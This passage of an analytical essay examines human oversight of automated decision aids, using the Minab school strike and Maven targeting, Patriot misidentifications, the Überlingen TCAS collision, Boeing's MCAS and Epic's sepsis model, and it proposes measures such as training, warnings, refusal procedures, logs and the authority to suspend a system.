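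Those figures make even a very accurate classifier dangerous. If it mistook a friendly sortie for a missile only once in 10,000 times, it would misidentify about four aircraft alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the missile symbols on the screens would be friendly aircraft. This error rate is hypothetical, and the true number of opportunities for error was larger because several batteries could track the same aircraft.

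On the Vincennes, the crew passed around wrong information while the correct information was in the ship's computers. They needed it in a form they could take in at a glance. The Patriot battery's computer wrongly identified an aircraft as a missile, and the crew had almost no way to tell. They needed a source outside the system, or to have learned beforehand that aircraft could set off the missile warning. An on-screen explanation might have done the Patriot crew harm. "Flies like a missile, no friendly reply" would have been quick to read and an accurate account of how the software classified the aircraft, but it would have made firing look even more reasonable.

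### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. In a written statement to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven and a related data platform enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also wrote that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. These two reductions probably describe different steps, and neither measures how long a person spent looking at each target.

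*U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that US forces also used Anthropic's AI in strikes in the Middle East, hours after President Trump announced that the government would stop using the company's tools. The article covers the campaign as a whole and does not establish who or what chose any particular target.

On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release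 findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

Public knowledge of the strike on an Iranian primary school comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters. The fullest summary is *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which relays US reporting of 19 September. Years earlier, US intelligence had listed the site as a military facility. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the change, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI.

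Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent entries in the intelligence it drew on. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

Others dispute that AI was to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans approved them, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. David Petraeus, a retired general, has given his opinion that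 a human made the final decision. However, EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Some headlines go well beyond the evidence, such as Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article that also lists old intelligence and staffing cuts among the causes.

None of this shows that a model misread anything, because a program that worked perfectly could still have recommended the site if the database listed it as military. An explanation such as "listed as a military facility" would have matched the database but not what was actually in the town. It would have been more useful to show when someone last confirmed the entry, because a reviewer who saw that nobody had checked it for many years would have had a reason to look at a recent photograph.

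There was probably time to do so. Bloomberg's investigation, as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, found that staff did weeks or months of work in days, reassessing and approving more than a thousand potential targets. To use invented staffing figures, ten reviewers working twelve hours a day for three days would have had about 21 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. A Patriot crew had one minute. Buildings do not move, though planners can have good military reasons to hit many sites at once, before an enemy disperses. Even so, the deadline came from the plan rather than an incoming missile, and commanders could have dropped unconfirmed sites from the first day's list.

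Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir has changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. These changes address the gap that investigators described. But they also give staff better grounds to assume that the software has checked the intelligence, which could strengthen the expectation that caused trouble before.

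### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September CNN reported another error from the same war. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report that circulated in the spring falsely described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the mistake shortly before the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Military planes were already in the air, and one of CNN's sources thought the episode had "almost started a war".

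The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and does not establish what caused the error. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link, accurately summarised a bad source, or given a cautious answer that the analyst misread. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, but concedes that nobody outside knows how the analyst used the software or how the error came to light. If a routine check caught it, other units could adopt the same check, but they could not rely on a chance discovery, such as a lucky phone call.

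Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. A commander reading an intelligence report may not know that a chatbot contributed to it, and so may not know there is an AI output to question.

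### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that documents it had obtained from the UK Ministry of Defence describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon and that "there must be context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* quotes this policy and calls it vague to the point of meaninglessness.

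The two statements are compatible if "context-appropriate" can mean very little involvement in some contexts. How serious that is depends largely on which steps are automatic. Few people would object to software that sorts drone footage by default and alerts a human when it finds a vehicle. Software that approves targets by default would be far more serious, because people would see only the cases it marked as doubtful. It would have approved the Minab entry unless something had flagged the entry as out of date, and the Patriot software did not mark the Tornado as doubtful.

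The British army wants faster targeting and has given 26 companies contracts to develop AI that supports targeting decisions. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, sets out how a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons could help British forces find and strike targets quickly alongside NATO allies. According to the paper, success depends on trust and organisation as well as technology. An earlier RUSI study, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, recommends keeping robust safeguards as automation speeds up targeting.

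### Whether approval is a real check at this pace

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on 16 September. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including one each from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Witnesses said that a person's approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because the software also shortens the time in which anyone can intervene (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern was not limited to autonomous weapons. People can also lose control of decisions when software only makes recommendations, if nobody has time to disagree.

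The most-cited example comes from Gaza. In 2024, intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine *+972* that staff had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Some officers described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Twenty seconds would allow very little independent examination, but the interviews are anonymous and the military has not released records that would confirm or refute them.

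Human review can also be a real check, as it was in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported a small number of American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Petrov had only minutes, but he had a reason from outside the system to doubt the alarm, because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. The retired US general David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports or controls the chain of decisions leading to a strike, and whether commanders keep appropriate human judgment. That distinction is sound, but a log showing human approval for every strike cannot establish whether AI supports or controls a headquarters' decisions.

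Supporters of military AI also argue that better information saves civilians, and Minab gives them a strong example. A note that could have saved the school had been in a US government system for years. Software could have matched it to the target list. Software could also compare every site on a list with recent photographs, which tired reviewers will not do a thousand times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found systems that did not exchange information, a gap that AI is supposed to close. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for autonomy, because AI handles information at a speed and scale no human team can match.

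Whether civilians benefit depends on what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts the work of preparing a target from an hour to ten minutes, staff can use the other fifty minutes to check it or to prepare five more. Suppose a force strikes 200 targets with an error rate of 4%, making 8 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but the force strikes 1,000 targets, it makes 20 mistakes. (This calculation leaves out lives that might be saved if a faster campaign ended the war sooner.) Stanley gave Congress figures for targets and time saved but no error rate, so the figures cannot show whether mistakes are falling or rising.

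Critics tend to treat speed itself as the danger. Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting significantly erodes oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". He is right that a faster pace removes chances to notice mistakes unless someone deliberately keeps them. Officers who share a decision with software may also feel slightly less responsible for it, as the cadets in Brussels did. But "inevitably" is too strong, because reviewers who get a complete file in ten minutes may judge it better than those who get half a file in a day.

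### Signs that approval has become nominal

The leaders of a coalition that includes ARI asked in a letter to Congress that a human operator approve every target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". An inspector could look for evidence of that judgment in a headquarters' logs.

The acceptance rate is the easiest to calculate, and it sets a limit on how many errors reviewers can be catching:

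share of wrong recommendations caught ≤ share of all recommendations rejected / share of all recommendations that are wrong

If a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers reject 1% of its recommendations, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. But a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that reviewers are missing errors, because reviewers of an excellent system should accept nearly everything. The inspector therefore needs an estimate of the error rate that does not come from the reviewers.

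The time available for each case should also be compared with the time a proper review takes. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites a report that small army teams could make up to "1,000 tactical decisions an hour". For a team of 20 people who each decide alone, that is 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough to reroute a supply truck but not to read the evidence against a person. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, describes a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review a man's risk score. The analyst looks at some machine-translated posts, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. The log would record this as a human review, with no sign that the analyst had too little time.

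| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject far fewer recommendations than the known error rate | Wrong recommendations are getting through | The system is more accurate on these cases than in testing |
| Approvals take less time than the required checks | Reviewers are skipping checks | A colleague made the checks earlier |
| Reviewers speed up when the queue grows | The workload sets the pace | The added cases are simple ones |
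| Reviewers give no reasons, or paste the same one each time | Nobody can tell what they considered | The form has no space for reasons |
| Reviewers do not open the evidence | They are approving a score or a summary | They already know the site |
| Rejecting needs a justification but approving does not | Agreeing is the easy choice | Engineers use the justifications to fix errors |
| Reviewers see only the data that the system used | They can repeat its mistakes but not find them | Another office checks against separate sources |

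The last sign is the hardest to detect from a log and perhaps the most important. A reviewer could have spent 21 minutes on the Minab entry, opened every document and written a careful reason for the decision, and still have approved a strike on a school if everything in the file came from the same outdated record.

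## Providing transparency before and after the decision

The people who reviewed the Minab entry probably had time to read a better file. But airline pilots sometimes have to follow an automated instruction within five seconds, which is too little time for an explanation to help. Aviation has dealt with this problem since the early 1990s, mainly by informing pilots before the flight and investigators after it.

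### How TCAS works out a warning

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, as a last resort in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, describes the method in a booklet on TCAS II, the version that gives pilots instructions. The unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It then estimates the seconds left until the aircraft are closest:

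time to closest approach = distance (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots) × 3,600

The unit does a similar calculation for altitude and compares the results with thresholds that depend on how high the aircraft is flying. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the thresholds are 48 seconds for a first alert and 35 seconds for a second. Two aircraft closing at 710 knots reach these thresholds when they are about 9.5 and 6.9 nautical miles apart. The unit also applies fixed distance and altitude limits, because time thresholds alone would miss an aircraft that approaches very slowly.

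At the first alert, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. The second alert, a resolution advisory, is an instruction such as "Climb, climb". To choose the direction, the unit projects both a climb and a descent and compares how far each would separate the aircraft. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The pilots can see the other aircraft on a display, but they get no reason for the direction chosen.

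The designers assumed that a pilot would react within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft in level flight with 35 seconds left would then climb or descend about 710 feet, which exceeds the unit's target of 600 feet of separation at this height. If the pilot first spent 13 seconds reading a 50-word explanation, the aircraft would move only about 385 feet.

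### Why pilots are right to obey

Pilots have good reason to follow a TCAS instruction they cannot check, because others tested the system first. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with its display hidden from the pilots, so that observers could judge the alerts without affecting the flight. Five years later, pilots used an improved version for another 1,200 hours. Engineers also simulated millions of encounters. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would reduce near-collisions by more than 90 percent.

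TCAS causes some of the near-collisions that still occur. Pilots would be right to disobey it in those cases, but they have little chance of recognising them in five seconds. The main exception is when a pilot can definitely see the other aircraft, and the FAA allows pilots to disobey TCAS in that situation.

The harm a mistake can do matters as much as the test results. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, although an overreaction can injure passengers or bring the aircraft too close to a third aircraft. For the Patriot crews of 2003, following a wrong classification meant shooting down an aircraft. Obeying a system is easier to justify when it has one narrow task, has passed tests on it, and does little damage when it gives a false alarm.

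### What happened at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working collision avoidance system (TCAS). *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, shows how both crews came to descend.

A controller working alone in Zurich was handling a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot obeyed. On the Russian jet, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the commander answered, "He is guiding us down", according to the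 FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The controller, who did not know about either TCAS instruction, then repeated his own.

The Russian crew's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet the airline's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. International rules were unclear too. The BFU concluded that only one response to an advisory can be permitted, because the system depends on both crews following the coordinated instructions from their TCAS units.

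A message lasting about a second, such as "Other aircraft descending", might have changed the commander's mind. But two TCAS II units always choose opposite directions when they coordinate, so pilots can learn this once in training. Cockpit displays should be kept for facts that vary from case to case. The Russian crew had completed TCAS training, but their simulators did not include the system, so they could not practise a conflict between the two instructions.

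Swiss rules now require pilots to follow advisories immediately, even against a controller's instruction, as FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025) confirms. Despite clear rules, pilots often fly advisories incorrectly, according to Michalski and Drozdowski's (2022) study of radar recordings for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that over 12 months in the core of Europe, pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and moved in the opposite direction in 34%. Radar does not show why they did so, and some may have had the other aircraft in sight. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly the manoeuvre on autopilot, which removes this source of error but leaves the crew more dependent on the system.

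### ACAS X and its tables

People wrote the rules in TCAS, but the rules can still be hard to follow. The logic grew more complex over the years, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test it, describes improvements as difficult to design and validate. Katz (2025) includes its successor, ACAS X, among the solutions regulators have accepted. ACAS X replaces much of the handwritten logic with tables of numbers that a computer calculates before the system goes into service.

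Engineers supply a model of how aircraft are likely to move and a cost for each undesirable event, such as a collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversed instruction. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. In simplified form, it calculates:

cost of an instruction now = its immediate cost + average of the lowest costs available in the situations that may follow

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the chance of a collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with an alert telling the pilot to climb, the expected penalty is 50 without the alert and 10 + 10 = 20 with it, so the unit issues the alert. If the chances were 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties would be 5 and 11, and the unit would stay silent.

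An engineer who finds the numbers 50 and 20 in the table cannot tell which of the many possible flight paths account for the difference. A rule such as "alert at 35 seconds" is far easier to read. But the list of costs is short, and anyone who sees it can ask why one collision should count as much as 1,000 alerts. TCAS spreads that judgment over many thresholds and special cases.

Pilots cannot inspect either system in flight, so the case for obeying ACAS X also depends on testing. ACAS X still gives pilots simple instructions, but they lose a simple rule for predicting when an alert will come, so they need more practice with examples. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) draws on FAA introductions to both systems.

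### What operators can learn beforehand

EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for knowledge from training that lets operators work out for themselves why a system has acted. For the blood-pressure alarm, nurses might need to know little more than that the score closely follows the current pressure. A nurse who knows this has a rough explanation of most alarms before they sound.

A hospital can test this knowledge by showing nurses recorded pressure traces and asking whether the alarm would sound. The test should include cases where the alarm was wrong, because a nurse who can predict only the correct alarms has not learned when to doubt them. If experienced nurses do no better than chance, the hospital should not count its training as explanation.

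Operators also need to know the system's limits, in terms they can recognise on the job. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no climb or descend instructions below about 1,000 feet above the ground. Both limits mean that pilots must keep looking out of the window. Similarly, a nurse can use the warning "Not tested in patients with a severely irregular heartbeat" at the bedside, but cannot act on "Developed on recordings from 1,334 patients".

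The FAA wants pilots to practise many kinds of encounter in simulators because some pilots see few real advisories. Practice should also include known failures, such as the false alarms that were missing from the Patriot crew's training. Crews who rehearse only with correct advice learn to follow it, and may not know what to do when the system is wrong.

### Warnings and refusals during the decision

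An operator who has no time to read an explanation may still have time to notice a warning that the system is unreliable. TCAS continuously checks its own equipment and the data from its own aircraft, warns of any failure, and can disable the affected functions. EASA asks for similar monitoring of machine-learning systems. The monitoring should cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, because readings that are each normal can form a combination unlike any in the training data.

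In Zurich, the lack of such a warning was critical. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting paths. Nothing on the screen showed that the alert was off, and the controller did not know, so the absence of an alert looked the same as a safe situation. The BFU recommended that workstations show when the alert is unavailable.

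*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards and research. Its examples include a decision aid that notifies people when it lacks the data to make a recommendation, and a robot that enters a safe mode when it fails. When data is missing, withholding advice is often better than giving it with a caveat, since a hurried operator may notice only the advice. But no monitor can detect every problem. TCAS, for example, depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and a wrong but plausible figure may trigger no warning.

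Operators also need a clear way to refuse a system's instruction. Under FAA guidance, pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. If they don't follow it, they take over responsibility for separation. They must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, because the other crew may be relying on them. A refusal procedure should therefore specify what the operator does instead.

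Staff could refuse a bedside alarm's recommendation with one button press and record the reason after the patient is stable, so that agreeing is not quicker than refusing.

### Gaining time

An earlier alert can give an operator minutes instead of seconds to decide. The missing visual alert in Zurich would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller could have kept the aircraft properly separated with an ordinary instruction until 1 minute 43 seconds before the collision, so he would have had about 45 seconds to notice the alert and speak.

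Alerting operators earlier usually causes more false alarms, as it did when researchers lowered the blood-pressure alarm's threshold. In the early 1970s, the FAA and the airlines rejected several collision-warning systems because constant alarms near busy airports would have destroyed crews' confidence in them. In some encounters, TCAS delays an instruction by up to five seconds in case the other aircraft is about to level off.

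Operators can also gain time by taking a reversible action first. A dispatcher can send an ambulance while still questioning the caller, then recall it. A nurse can prepare a drug without injecting it. This is worthwhile only if the operator learns something in the meantime. Suppose 60% of alarms are right, an unnecessary injection does 40 units of harm, and waiting 30 seconds does 10 units when the alarm is right. Treating every patient immediately does an average of 0.4 × 40 = 16 units of harm per alarm. Waiting itself does an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it reduces total harm if the nurse can use those seconds to recognise more than 6/16, or about 38%, of the false alarms without dismissing any true ones.

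Delay can lead to deaths or the loss of a military advantage, and sometimes that is reason enough not to wait. Pilots who wait after a TCAS instruction lose the separation they need, and a crew that holds its fire may die if the missile is real. An enemy who learns that crews pause when in doubt can also try to create doubt. A holding action therefore needs a time limit, and everyone should know in advance what happens when it runs out. The case against waiting is weaker when the target is a building on a list, so a commander who refuses to wait for a recent photograph should have to state what would be lost by waiting a few hours.

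Organisations can also give each person fewer cases to handle at once. The Zurich controller had only three aircraft, but they were on two radio frequencies and he had to move between two workstations. Just before the collision he was dealing with the third aircraft, a late arrival at another airport. The BFU recommended having at least two controllers on duty at all times and an additional one for such arrivals. This costs money, as does limiting how many targets each officer reviews in an hour. Software can help by putting alarms in order of priority. In the cockpit, for example, warnings about the ground or dangerous winds silence the TCAS voice, so pilots do not hear competing instructions.

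### What a log has to contain

The BFU could reconstruct the last minute at Überlingen almost second by second because it had flight data, cockpit recordings, radar tracks, radio messages and the memory of the Russian jet's TCAS unit. The crash had destroyed the Boeing's unit, which is a good reason to store copies of important records elsewhere.

Investigators knew less about the control room. The BFU recommended recording the background sound at controllers' desks and exactly what their screens display. A log of a system's outputs is not enough to establish what the operator saw or heard. In Zurich, an alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

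EASA's concept paper describes a record that would let investigators put inputs and outputs in order, find where communication with the user failed, and identify unexpected behaviour. The record may need to include images of what the user did. For the blood-pressure alarm, the log should contain the pressure wave, the software version, the score, any quality warnings, other alarms sounding at the time, and the nurse's response.

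Such detailed records can make staff fear punishment. Some Zurich controllers already distrusted their company's internal reporting system for that reason. Before a hospital starts recording, it should decide who may see the log and for what purpose. Otherwise, nurses may stop reporting mistakes nobody else noticed.

### Explaining and learning afterwards

An affected person or their family should be told what the system advised, what the operator did, what information neither had, and what has changed since. A safety investigation may not provide all of this. The BFU investigated to prevent accidents, and German law excludes blame and liability from such reports. It published its findings almost two years after the collision. Three months before publication, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the Zurich controller. Nobody can know whether an earlier account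 would have prevented the killing, but the report placed much of the responsibility on managers who had long tolerated one-person night shifts. Organisations should give families the confirmed facts early and correct the account as the investigation continues.

Reviewers should look at the instructions operators reject as well as those they accept. Pilots ignored most of the early TCAS instructions to reverse a climb or descent. Engineers took this as evidence about the system and changed it, so that in many such encounters its first instruction is to limit the climb or descent. Pilots also sometimes responded to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster instead of more slowly. The next version replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

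Refusals can also show how often a system is wrong, because the outcome is not obscured by treatment. If a nurse does not treat the patient and the pressure holds steady, the alarm was probably false. However, nurses mainly refuse alarms they doubt, so the error rate among refusals will overstate the rate for all alarms.

Reviews based on voluntary reports can miss a great deal. The FAA's booklet describes responses in the wrong direction as rarely reported, whereas the radar study found them in about a third of cases. The two sources cover different periods and airspace, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the recordings. Guidance from EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA explains how to assess pilots' compliance from flight data.

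The organisation must also give someone the authority to suspend a system without waiting for a full investigation. It should name that person and set the grounds in advance, such as two unexplained failures of the same kind in a week. Suspension also has risks, since switching off every TCAS unit would remove a protection that prevents most near-collisions. It may be safer to suspend one function, or to stop using the system for one group of patients. Everyone who relies on the system must know that it is off, which the controller in Zurich did not.

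Even a prompt review, which can help a family understand a death and protect later patients, comes too late for the person who died to object or for the operator to decide differently. Safety changes can also take years. In 2001, pilots in Japan manoeuvred against a TCAS instruction and nearly collided with another aircraft. The collision at Überlingen followed the next year, but standards bodies did not approve revised logic for such encounters until 2008. Organisations therefore cannot substitute good logs for testing when a decision could kill someone.

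The table assigns the measures by the time an operator has to decide.

| Measure | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | Rehearse the response and known failures until both are familiar | Practise predicting the system and checking for common faults | Learn where the data come from and how they go out of date |
| Operating limits | A few that operators can recognise immediately | A short list beside the device | Full limits, with results for different kinds of case |
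| Warning of unreliability | One sound or symbol, with advice withheld where that is safer | One line naming the fault and what to check | Details of missing or old data, to resolve before approval |
| Refusal | Grounds and alternative action fixed in advance | One action now, with the reason recorded later | A written reason and a second reviewer |
| Gaining time | Earlier alerts; holding only if it does not use up the escape time | A reversible action with a time limit | Postpone doubtful cases and limit the number per reviewer |
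| Log | Automatic record of inputs, outputs, displays, sounds and actions | The same, plus a short note from the operator | The same, plus the evidence opened and the reasons given |
| Explanation to the affected person or family | A general account beforehand where possible, and a full one afterwards | The same | Before the decision where possible, otherwise afterwards |
| Review | Every event, if events are rare | All refusals and a sample of acceptances | The same, checked against separate sources |
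| Authority to suspend | Operators can switch to a safer mode; a named manager can withdraw the system | The shift leader can stop using it | Any reviewer can halt a case; a named official can halt them all |

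## Relying on designers when the operator cannot check

When operators have no time to check a system in an emergency, they rely on preparation, and most of that preparation depends on what the designers know and are willing to disclose. Crews can rehearse a failure only if someone has told them it can happen, and a log contains only the signals its designers chose to record.

### Depending on experts and trusting them

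In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. If a layperson has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reasons to believe the claim. Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the group arrived at a given number.

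A nurse who cannot check an alarm relies on the hospital, which relies on a regulator, which relies largely on data from the manufacturer. If each of these three links is reliable 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain is reliable about 86% of the time. But a hospital that only repeats the manufacturer's data adds no evidence, however many people have passed the data on.

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) distinguished relying on someone from trusting them. Kant's neighbours, who treated his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had overslept, but he would not have betrayed them. Trusting people means leaving them able to harm you because you expect them not to want to. You can also rely on people without trusting them, as in Baier's example of shoppers who count on security guards to frighten off anyone who might poison the food.

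On this account, a nurse relies on the alarm but trusts, if anyone, the people who made it. She would be disappointed if a worn cable silenced the alarm, but betrayed if the manufacturer had known about a fault and left it out of the manual. Wood makes a similar distinction, using research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that separates trust in performance (capability and reliability) from moral trust (sincerity and ethics). A targeting system might find enemy vehicles very reliably but never take account of the civilians beside them. A good test record supports trust in performance, but it is little evidence of whether the people who published it left out bad results, so even the philosophical case for relying on proven systems assumes some honesty.

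Operators who see an explanation on the screen still depend on the designers, who build the explanation as well as the system. The designers decide which comparison the explanation uses, how many reasons it lists and what it omits. An operator who doubts the designers' accuracy figures has just as much reason to doubt their explanations, and has less time to test them in an emergency.

### Concealment: Boeing's MCAS

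Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, engineers added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It did this without the pilots' approval and relied on only one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

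The Lion Air pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. In 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements to let it leave the description out, and the group agreed, believing that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions. By then, engineers had extended MCAS to ordinary low-speed flight. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the change. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

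The approval also depended on US guidance that assumed a pilot would respond to a fault of this kind within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at roughly 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 within ten. In one of Boeing's simulator sessions, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or airlines about this. The US National Transportation Safety Board said that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a bad sensor would trigger. The Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening while the control column shook and their instruments disagreed.

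Boeing had reasons for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It expected the system to operate very rarely, and it thought a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots already had a procedure. A manual that describes everything can also make the important parts harder to find. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew saved the same aircraft by switching off the stabiliser's motors, though a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit helped them. But these reasons do not excuse withholding the facts from the people whose job was to decide what pilots needed to know.

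Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second crash, but disclosure did not prevent it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's motors, but the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the stabiliser back by hand. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, Boeing had to give crews protection that disclosure had not, by making MCAS compare two sensors and limiting how far it could act. Pilots also had to train for it in simulators.

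### Overstated performance: the Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US electronic health records company, built a model into its software to warn staff about sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic's documents gave the model's AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, which Caruana and colleagues also used for their pneumonia models, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and guessing scores 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, it flagged 6,971 admissions, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It gave no alert for the other two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it.

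Part of the gap came from how each side counted, as with the blood-pressure alarm. When Wong and colleagues asked whether the score predicted sepsis within the next few hours, instead of at any time in the stay, they got an AUC of 0.72 to 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. Neither figure is false, but a nurse wants to know how many patients the alarm will miss and how often it will be wrong, and cannot learn either from an AUC.

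The timing of the alerts was another weakness. The model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors give once they suspect an infection. An alert that mostly reflects a doctor's existing suspicion can look accurate but come too late to help. In 2024 another Michigan team, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, looked only at scores calculated before anyone had ordered a blood culture and found that the model did about as well as guessing.

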